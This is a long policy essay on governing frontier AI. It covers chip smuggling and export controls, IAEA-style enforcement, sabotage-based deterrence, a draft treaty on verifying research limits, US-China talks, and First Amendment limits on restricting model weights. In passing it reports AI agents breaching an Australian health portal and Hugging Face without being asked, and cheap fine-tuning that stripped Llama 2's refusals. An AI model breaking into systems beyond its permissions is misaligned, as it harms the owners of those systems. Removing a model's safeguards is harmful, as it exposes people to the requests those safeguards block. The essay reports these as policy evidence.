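In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, a Californian who allegedly shipped servers worth more than $300 million to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* describes one order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million. If every server cost the same and held eight chips, as is common, $300 million would buy about 8,500 chips. At the rate in the earlier example, those chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 340 days. One alleged smuggler using false paperwork may therefore have supplied nearly as many chips as that example requires.

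Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers have taken into China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that the number for 2024 alone was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. Engadget, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports that American officials now believe the total is at least 115,000. That many chips in a single cluster could complete the example run in 25 days, though smuggled chips are probably spread across many sites. Nvidia replies that Chinese buyers don't need smuggled hardware because Huawei's chips have improved. It also refuses to support or repair restricted products, which makes a large data centre that uses them hard to run.

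The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has few people to police this trade. Grunewald and Fist found that it had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, the region through which most of the alleged routes pass. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, also reports that the bureau has very little money for the task. The IAEA can send inspectors to count a state's declared stocks every year, but the bureau usually can't start investigating until it learns that a particular shipment looks suspicious.

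### The Megaspeed allegations

The case of Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, shows how long an investigation into suspected chip diversion can take. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*, which cites Bloomberg, reports that the company imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. American officials began investigating in 2024 whether some of it had gone to China. According to Business Standard's *Explained*, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and a month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents pursued the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then passed to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper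 procedure.

Commerce put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List on 23 November 2026, so suppliers need a licence to send them American technology and will probably not get one. About two weeks earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls the accusation groundless. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Commerce had added no companies to the list since October 2025, so the delay in listing Megaspeed was not specific to that company.

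The listing does not establish that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the rule, which refers to a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. By the time of the listing, the investigation had lasted about two years, about two and a half times as long as the 290-day training run in the example, and investigators had published no finding about where the chips were. An IAEA inspector who could not account for a significant quantity of plutonium for that long would have missed the detection goal by nearly two years.

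### The year-end defence bill

Congress is close to requiring something like material accounting for chips. Citing unnamed sources, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence package, which still had to pass.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had earlier called such tracking untested and perhaps impossible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to install its own tracking software, which American officials could use for audits. Software can report that a chip has moved, much as a broken IAEA seal shows that someone has opened a container of nuclear material. But IAEA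 inspectors apply and check their own seals, while Nvidia would supply the software that tracks the chips it sells. Regulators would have to test whether a customer could make a chip report a false location.

The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months, and would restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. Lau and colleagues describe an updated draft with a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking machines, which addresses Horowitz and Kahn's point that Chinese firms may replicate the supply chain. But negotiators softened the act so that companies such as ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission.

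### Chips as a means of coercion

Export controls have made advanced chips harder and riskier for Chinese developers to obtain, but they have not kept the chips out of China. The largest potential supply was legal. The Commerce Department approved more than seven times as many chips for Chinese buyers as the minimum number officials think had been smuggled in. A government's threat to withhold chips is less credible when it keeps changing its mind about allowing their sale. The threat also weakens if buyers stop wanting the chips, and Maruccia mentions reports that Chinese authorities have told companies to stop using foreign ones.

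American export controls on AI chips were not meant to make AI safer. They bar Chinese developers from buying the best American chips regardless of their safety practices, and they set no safety conditions for American developers. The controls therefore provide evidence that denying chips can slow a rival, but almost none about whether a developer would improve its safety practices to keep its supply. Belfield's plan would test that by making access to chips depend on compliance.

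A government could apply the same condition to developers at home. This would be more likely to succeed than applying it abroad, since American developers run large data centres at known addresses and would struggle to hide a purchase of 100,000 chips behind a shell company. But they already own many chips, so blocking further sales would delay the next generation of models without affecting the training runs under way. To stop those runs, officials would need the power to order a shutdown.

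## Enforcement between states: international control plans, inspections and threats of force

A government can order a company on its own territory to shut down a data centre, but nobody has that authority over another government. A state that wants a rival to stop something dangerous has to offer it a benefit, withhold one or threaten force. In 1946 the United States proposed giving an international body that kind of authority over governments, but only for nuclear energy.

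### The Baruch Plan

The proposal began as a report by a committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who had run a federal power agency. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who drafted it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the drafters did not think inspections would be enough. They wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium, mine and refine it, and carry out every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still run power reactors, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" so that nobody could make weapons from it. (Scientists believed at the time that this was possible, but it is not.)

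International ownership would have made violations much easier to recognise. An inspector who found a government running its own enrichment plant would not have needed to work out what the plant was for, because any national plant would have been illegal. The authority would also have spread its facilities among several countries, so that no state would end up with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

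According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on transparency and cooperation instead of immediate penalties. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States in the talks, added penalties in the version he presented to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Under his plan, violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them.

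The Soviet Union would have had to take the first risk, because the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources and let the United States keep its bombs until a later stage. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because Washington could abandon the process early after learning a good deal and giving up little. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would destroy all atomic bombs within three months, punish violators under their own laws and keep the veto. Since only the United States had any bombs, it would have disarmed first and then relied on Soviet courts to punish any officials there who broke the agreement.

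In December the commission voted for Baruch's plan by ten to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was understood as a refusal. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks had more than enough reasons to fail. Distrust had grown since early 1945, and the two powers' interests conflicted around the world. By mid-1946 American officials had lost any hope of agreement and were negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet side also wanted propaganda, along with information about the American bomb. Historians know far less about Soviet decisions than American ones, so nobody can say with confidence whether a more generous offer would have done better.

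Baruch's main issue was removing the veto over punishments, but Zaidi and Dafoe think this was probably worthless. If a great power broke the agreement, the only real sanction would be the threat of war, and other states could threaten war with or without a vote. An AI treaty would face the same limit. Its members could agree on a voting rule for punishing a small country, but the rule would not make it safer to punish the United States or China.

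The talks also had less time than most American officials realised. Two senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

### What the atomic agency can do about a violation

The IAEA, founded in 1957, has much weaker powers than Baruch's authority would have had. When its inspectors find a violation, they report it to the director general, who takes it to a board of 35 member countries. The board can demand a remedy, cut off technical assistance and report the case to the Security Council. It can also recommend that the agency's full membership suspend the offending state's rights. Only the council can impose binding sanctions or authorise force, and any of its five permanent members can veto either.

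North Korea is the clearest case of good detection followed by weak enforcement. In 1992 the agency concluded from samples that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites, and the board reported it to the Security Council in April 1993. The council asked it to reconsider but imposed no penalty. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 until 2002, when North Korea expelled the inspectors. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month. The council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

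In Iraq, enforcement did not follow detection. The agency missed the secret weapons programme of the 1980s, and inspectors dismantled it only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War of 1991 and the council had given them access to almost any site. On 7 March 2003, the agency's director general reported that he had found no evidence of a revived programme. An American-led coalition invaded less than two weeks later, partly on the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, but found no revived programme either.

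Iran has faced nearly every kind of coercion. The board found it in violation in 2005, and the Security Council imposed sanctions the following year. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew from that agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in violation. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. The Security Council had authorized neither attack. The agency estimated that Iran had about 441 kg of 60% enriched uranium when the attacks began. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The strikes damaged the enrichment plants, but Iran then suspended cooperation and the inspectors left, so for months afterwards the agency could not verify where the enriched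 uranium was.

The 2015 agreement did include a punishment that no veto could block. If a party complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted, so vetoing that vote would only help to restore them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. An agreement can therefore include the veto-proof punishment Baruch wanted, but governments must still be willing to apply it. An "IAEA for AI" would have the same weakness, however good its inspectors were.

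### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed that states deter one another without waiting for a council. They argue that a state has two reasons to fear a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. The rival might succeed and dominate everyone else, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone, including itself. In either case the threatened state would rather stop the project, and they think it usually could.

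Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin by spying on a rival's project. If it saw a bid for dominance, it could have hackers or insiders quietly spoil the training run, then attack the data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. To keep such a conflict limited, they want governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build data centres away from cities.

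A threat of attack can deter rivals only if they know which activity would provoke it. The main candidate is an "intelligence recursion", the proposal's term for AI systems carrying out AI research with little human help. If that made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would take one year. Each state also needs spying good enough to detect a rival approaching such a recursion, a target it can disable, and some confidence that an attack would not start a larger war.

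A simple calculation shows how hard it is to meet all these conditions at once. Let p be the chance that rivals stop the project, G the gain from winning the race and C the loss if the project is sabotaged. Racing is worthwhile if (1 − p)G is greater than pC, so the threat deters only if p is greater than G/(G + C). Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has an 80% chance of noticing the project in time, an 80% chance of being able to disable it and an 80% chance of being willing to do so. If these chances are independent, p is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If G is, say, four times C, the threat deters only if p is above 80%. Anyone who expects superintelligence to bring world dominance must think that G is enormous. Mutual assured destruction avoids this problem because the attacker's country would be destroyed, a far greater loss than a spoiled training run.

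Critics have attacked each condition. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that campaigns against building superintelligence, argued in 2025 that drawing the line at an intelligence recursion is too late, because rivals might have too little time to respond once they noticed one. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that spies who watch chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in algorithms, or mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one and prompt an attack on it. Three researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, doubted the comparison with mutual assured destruction, because nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack everyone can see, whereas a saboteur would have to strike first on uncertain evidence.

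Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied later that year. They argued that deterrence has never needed a perfectly sharp line, and that governments could clarify the line through negotiation. They also thought that states could learn enough about rival projects, because large data centres are hard to hide and AI companies are poorly protected against spies. They said critics should compare the risk of escalation with the alternatives, since a state that saw a rival close to superintelligence would have strong reasons to attack even without a published doctrine.

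The last point is persuasive as a prediction about frightened governments, but it does not show that their attacks would work. Past attacks on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. The Stuxnet computer worm probably wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war, but Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more effort into its secret programme, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the attack was one cause. Neither Iran nor Iraq was a nuclear power, and an attacker would have to be much more cautious about a data centre in China or the United States.

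Wang has since become chief AI officer at Meta, one of the companies in the race. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he published an essay in November 2026 saying he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

### A treaty with compulsory inspections

MIRI's governance researchers published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would ban the race. Governments would locate nearly all of the world's AI chips and put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s under monitoring. The treaty would outlaw training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold that regulators have commonly used for extra scrutiny. Companies could keep running existing models. If a state pressed ahead anyway, the others could take measures up to and including military attacks on its AI hardware. This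 is much the same threat as in the sabotage doctrine, but the draft adds an agreed limit and inspectors to check that states respect it.

The 16-chip limit is well suited to catching training runs. At the rate assumed for the H100 in the discussion of chip controls, 16 of them would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. Research needs much less computing. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them had been developed with fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity, or about 10^21 operations, which eight chips can perform in under four days. Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

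The treaty would ban some kinds of research as well as large training runs, since better algorithms would otherwise let developers do more and more with the chips they had. Scher leaves open exactly which research to ban and asks how governments could check that the ban was working. He lists 28 possible measures. Some would help find secret projects, and others would monitor known companies, check what registered chips are doing, or stop dangerous models and methods from spreading.

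For secret projects, Scher trusts whistleblowers and ordinary espionage most. He suggests the American securities regulator as a model. It pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family. Probably only tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so intelligence agencies would know roughly whom to watch. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would cut effort on such research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

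International inspectors might also search suspected sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of any facility in another member state at short notice, and the other state has no right to refuse. No member has used this power since the convention took effect nearly three decades ago. Demanding an inspection is a public accusation, and a government that turns out to be wrong will look foolish. An AI treaty would probably need routine inspections too, so that being inspected would not imply wrongdoing.

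Known companies are easier to monitor. Inspectors could work there full time, as they do at American nuclear plants, and AI tools could search a company's code for banned research and report nothing else, which would protect trade secrets. A small secret group might still discover a better algorithm on a few chips, but many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at larger scale, and a frontier training run needs thousands of chips. Inspectors could therefore review the code for every large run on monitored chips and treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of illegal research. The group could avoid this check only with a large secret data centre of its own.

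Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and automating AI research would make it worse. At present a covert project needs skilled people, any of whom could expose it. Once AI systems can do most of the research, it will mainly need chips and a copy of a capable model, leaving far fewer potential whistleblowers. Several of the other measures, especially those that check what chips are doing, need years of engineering that has barely begun. Some could also help a government spy on its critics or suppress legitimate science. Scher remains uncertain how easy verification would be. His evidence supports a narrower claim, that inspectors could police large training runs much better than ideas.

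### Talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments' agreements on AI so far don't limit development or provide for inspections. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com report, quotes both governments' statements. The statements differ mainly in vocabulary, with the White House now calling the technology "super intelligence". Axios reporter Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what they would tell each other.

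Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an obvious trigger for the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. The article also mentions that Australia has accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal. Triolo pointed out that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, since they can't pass on warnings they don't receive. They would then need to agree on a threshold and probably hire technical staff to run the channel. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that the relationship allows. He thinks China has little reason to accept limits because it is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

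The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, hoped for somewhat more on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The exchange would be useful even between rivals, although each side would have to decide how much a test method reveals about the model it was designed for.

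Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) shows him applying the rule to "any military decisions" in one sentence and only to major military actions in others. The difference is large because armies already use software to sort targets and intercept missiles. VOA found no mention of the agreement in written statements from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In 2024, President Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that agreement in writing.

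Trump told the same gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are their main unresolved issue.

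## Secrecy and prior approval: legal limits on treating AI models as weapons information

Ideas are harder to police than training runs, but American law has tried to control one set of ideas directly since 1946. Most government secrets are secret because an official classified them, and officials can normally classify only information that the government produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act instead defines a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing bomb material, and using that material to generate energy, except what the government has declassified. New data that fits the definition is secret as soon as someone produces it, so lawyers call it "born secret".

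Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, note that the rule on Restricted Data applies to universities and companies as well as government laboratories. A physicist who works out a better bomb design at home cannot legally publish it, even if no official has seen it. According to PolicyRisk's *§2274 Communication of Restricted Data*, people who disclose such data to harm the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Those who only had reason to believe the data would be used that way face up to ten years.

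Prosecutors rarely bring these charges, partly because a trial can reveal more secrets than the original leak. Officials have often relied on persuasion instead. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and the magazine burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed.

### The magazine that refused

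In 1979 a small left-wing magazine called *The Progressive* refused a similar request over an article by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with an economics degree and no security clearance. Morland had spent six months visiting weapons plants, interviewing employees and reading published sources, and had worked out the main features of the hydrogen bomb. He wanted to show that secrecy kept the public out of the debate on nuclear weapons without protecting anyone.

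The government asked a court to stop publication. Such an order is a prior restraint, which prevents speech instead of punishing it afterwards, and American judges presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment. In 1971 the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified a restraint. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that a restraint would be justified only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

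In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin thought the government had met this test. He conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb also takes a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the bomb sooner. He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would damage press freedom, which the country could later repair, while wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war.

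This comparison favours the government whenever the feared disaster is large enough, even if the article would hardly make it more likely. Someone who believes AI could cause human extinction could use the same argument against almost any machine learning paper.

The order kept the article out of print for about six months. During that time, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report with detailed bomb designs on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put it by mistake. Government scientists complained that the lawsuit had revealed that Morland's design was largely right. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, described his own design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A Wisconsin paper printed the letter in September, the government dropped its case, and *The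 Progressive* published the article in November. No appeals court ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

### Encryption as a munition

The controls on encryption are a closer precedent for AI, because they covered software that private companies and universities wrote for civilian use. Until 1996 the State Department listed most encryption software as a munition, along with missiles and tanks, and required a licence to export it. The government's reason was that good encryption would stop American intelligence agencies from reading foreign messages.

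From 1992, US companies could export encryption programs fairly easily if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys a second. At that rate, trying every possible key would take 12 seconds for 40 bits, about nine days for 56 bits and about 10^20 years for 128 bits.

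The rules exempted printed source code but required a licence for the same code on a floppy disk. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the popular email encryption program PGP, was under criminal investigation for almost three years after copies spread abroad. Prosecutors dropped the matter in 1996 without charging him. His supporters later printed the source code of a newer version as a set of books, shipped them to Europe legally and had volunteers scan the pages back into a computer.

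### The Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the early 1990s. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn any input into a short fingerprint. Bernstein thought the distinction was absurd and wrote Snuffle to show how to turn a hash function into an encryption program. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself. He asked the State Department whether he could publish it, and officials told him he needed a licence for the program, for instructions in English and even for the academic paper explaining the idea. They withdrew the demand about the paper after he sued in 1995.

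The district judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. That December, the Clinton administration moved civilian encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's export rules. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for authorities to recover keys. Bernstein still needed a licence to put Snuffle on the internet, so he added the Commerce Department to his lawsuit and won again in August 1997. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that Patel suspended her order two weeks later while the government appealed, which left the controls in force.

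In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals also ruled for Bernstein, two to one, in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The government had argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine. Judge Betty Fletcher replied that cryptographers use code to explain ideas to one another, as economists use graphs. She added that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that people's words should not lose protection for that reason. Her example is more relevant now that people direct AI agents in plain English. In dissent, Judge Thomas Nelson wrote that most people want encryption code for what it does, not to read it, so exporting it is conduct rather than speech.

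Fletcher's ruling depended heavily on the licensing procedure. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and the rules gave no more specific test. They had 90 days to decide but could refer a case to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant could not challenge a refusal in court. Fletcher explicitly did not hold that all software is speech.

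The decision never became binding precedent. In September 1999 the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999). The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Companies could then export most retail encryption products of any strength after one technical review, and programmers could post free source code online if they notified the government. Patel dismissed what remained of Bernstein's lawsuit in 2003, after officials said they did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against him.

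### What the encryption controls achieved

A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, concluded in 1996 that export controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary software. Companies disliked maintaining two versions of a product, so many Americans also got the weak encryption meant for export. The delay probably helped American intelligence agencies for several years, but outsiders can't measure how much because the agencies keep the results secret.

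The committee estimated that the controls cost at least a few hundred million dollars a year in lost sales. They also harmed security long after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force many browsers and websites to use the weakened keys of the 1990s, because programmers had never removed support for them. The controls also discouraged criticism. The Ninth Circuit quoted the committee's finding that software companies avoided publicly criticising the officials who decided their licences.

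By the late 1990s, US export controls on encryption had less left to protect. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in 1999, so customers often bought from another supplier when a licence was refused. Online shopping needed strong encryption, many members of Congress supported a bill to end the controls, and the government was losing in court. It is hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed to loosening the controls, since the commercial pressure might have been enough.

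### How model weights differ from published code

Encryption controls failed partly because a competent programmer could write a strong encryption program from a textbook. Nobody can recreate a frontier model's weights from a paper alone, because a rival who knows the method still needs the data, the chips and months of training. Controls on unpublished weights could therefore be much more effective than encryption controls were, as long as the developer prevents theft of the weights.

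The trick with the printed books would also fail, because a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill more than 600 million pages at 3,000 characters a page. A smuggler could instead send the file over an ordinary internet connection of one gigabit a second in a little over two hours.

The Biden administration's short-lived chip export rule of January 2025 also covered model weights. It would have required companies to get a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted weights that a developer had already published.

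Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights. Engineers write and discuss training code, but nobody reads a trillion numbers to learn what another person thinks. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. They write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code, but the court expressed no opinion on it because Snuffle, the encryption program in the case, did not involve any.

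Their conclusion that the First Amendment does not protect model weights may still be right, but the fact that people cannot read weights is a weak reason for it. A film on a disc is also a long string of numbers that only a machine can use, and the First Amendment protects films. A better reason is that developers do not choose most of what a model will write, whereas a director chooses what a film shows. Developers could answer that they choose a model's general character, and that researchers publish weights so that others can study them. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or model weights are speech.

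### When approval becomes a prior restraint

Mark and Scher examine two ways of restricting dangerous AI. One is to classify research, as the Atomic Energy Act does. To stop a paper in court, the government would probably have to meet the Pentagon Papers test. Judge Warren had evidence from real explosions of what a hydrogen bomb could do. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction from AI, and they found no clear precedent for a restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that AI agents can do harm without being asked to, but the damage was to a company and could be repaired, and it would not prove that a particular paper would cause a catastrophe.

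The other way is approval regulation, under which a developer needs permission to train a model, publish its weights or offer access to it online. If the First Amendment covers any of these activities, licensing them is an administrative prior restraint. Courts accept some restraints of this kind. The leading case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. From this and later cases, Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing law must give clear standards for approval and refusal, require a prompt decision, let the applicant go to court, and make the government justify a refusal.

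The last requirement conflicts with nuclear licensing and AI safety cases, which put the burden of proof on the applicant. If publishing weights is speech, the government might instead have to show that the model is dangerous. It would need its own evidence, perhaps from classified tests, and the developer would win if that evidence was inconclusive.

A licensing law also needs clear standards, but regulators have not agreed on a risk threshold for frontier models. A law that let officials refuse any model with "unacceptable risk" would resemble the encryption rule that Fletcher rejected. Engineers want a threshold so that they know what to prove, and a court might require one to stop officials from refusing a licence because they dislike the applicant.

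Courts would also ask whether the tests restrict particular content. A rule about when or how people may speak has to serve an important public interest. The test is stricter for a rule about what they may say, which has to serve a compelling interest and restrict little more speech than necessary. A requirement that models refuse to explain how to make a biological weapon is probably a rule about content. Mark and Scher think it could survive. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher expect judges to be more sceptical about the risk that people will lose control of AI.

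### Licensing the training run

A government would probably have an easier time in court if it required licences for large training runs rather than for publication. The Ninth Circuit discussed a Supreme Court example in which a city could abuse its building permit law to stop a newspaper from building a printing plant. Because such a law covers all buildings and gives officials few chances to censor anyone, judges wait for evidence of actual abuse. A licence to run tens of thousands of chips for months is more like a building permit than a film censor's approval. The authority could ask about the amount of compute, the security of the site and the plan for stopping the run without needing to know what the model might output.

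Judges have often let the government regulate what software does. Mark and Scher cite a case in which a court let the government prosecute an engineer for exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor, although he argued that code is speech. In another case, from 2000, an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

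Developers could still reasonably object that a licence only for language models might resemble a special Minnesota tax on paper and ink. The Supreme Court struck down that tax in 1983 because it singled out the press, even though buying ink is not speech. Congress could reduce the legal risk by setting a compute limit that applied equally to models for chatting, weather forecasting and drug design. It would also have to give an agency the licensing power explicitly, because the Court no longer lets agencies infer authority over major economic questions from vague or old laws.

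Licensing the training run would also let officials act before any weights exist. But it would not cover models that developers have already trained, or a dangerous ability that somebody adds later with a little extra training.

### Why an order to withdraw weights comes too late

Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, someone posted them on a public message board. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but copies kept circulating. A government could go further than Meta by ordering the publisher to stop distribution, fining sites that host the files and forbidding cloud companies to run the model. Those measures would discourage businesses and casual users but would do little to stop a criminal group or foreign government that had its own copy.

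The developer can't repair copies of a model that other people already have, because those people can ignore a safer new version. They can also remove the model's protections. In 2023, researchers spent less than $200 on extra training to make the largest Llama 2 chat model comply with most of the harmful requests it had been trained to refuse.

A ban on publication in one country also becomes less effective when developers elsewhere publish similar models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The second figure may be the better guide to how long an American ban would remain effective, because Chinese companies now publish most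 of the strongest open-weight models. Both estimates combine scores on many tests, so they may understate the gap if developers tune their models to the tests.

### What a few months are worth

A delay of a few months can still matter, and Judge Warren noted that Germany's V-1 and V-2 weapons came too late to change the outcome of the Second World War. Physicists had begun keeping results secret before any law required it. Mark and Scher quote Arvin Quist's history of classification, which describes how in 1940 scientists in America withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it.

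How much it helps to delay an AI model's release depends on what defenders can do with the time. Suppose that a new model is very good at finding security holes, and that software companies with early access can fix 10% of the remaining holes each month. After three months 73% of the holes would remain, and after seven months 48%. A delay would help less against biological weapons, because new vaccines and better ventilation usually take years to reach everyone. Delaying the release of open weights would also hurt outside researchers, who use them to study how models fail, and small companies, which use them to avoid depending on a few large suppliers.

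A short delay with a fixed end would also be easier to defend in court than an indefinite ban. Congress could, for example, give an agency 90 days to test a model before its developer published the weights, and let publication go ahead unless the agency persuaded a judge to stop it. The agency would have to work much faster than most do now. It would normally need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act before it could send developers a standard questionnaire. The steps Mark and Scher list for this approval add up to 268 days, longer than either of Epoch's estimates, and they expect the agency to need a new approval each time its safety requirements change.

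## Security review of AI models in the United States and pressure on developers

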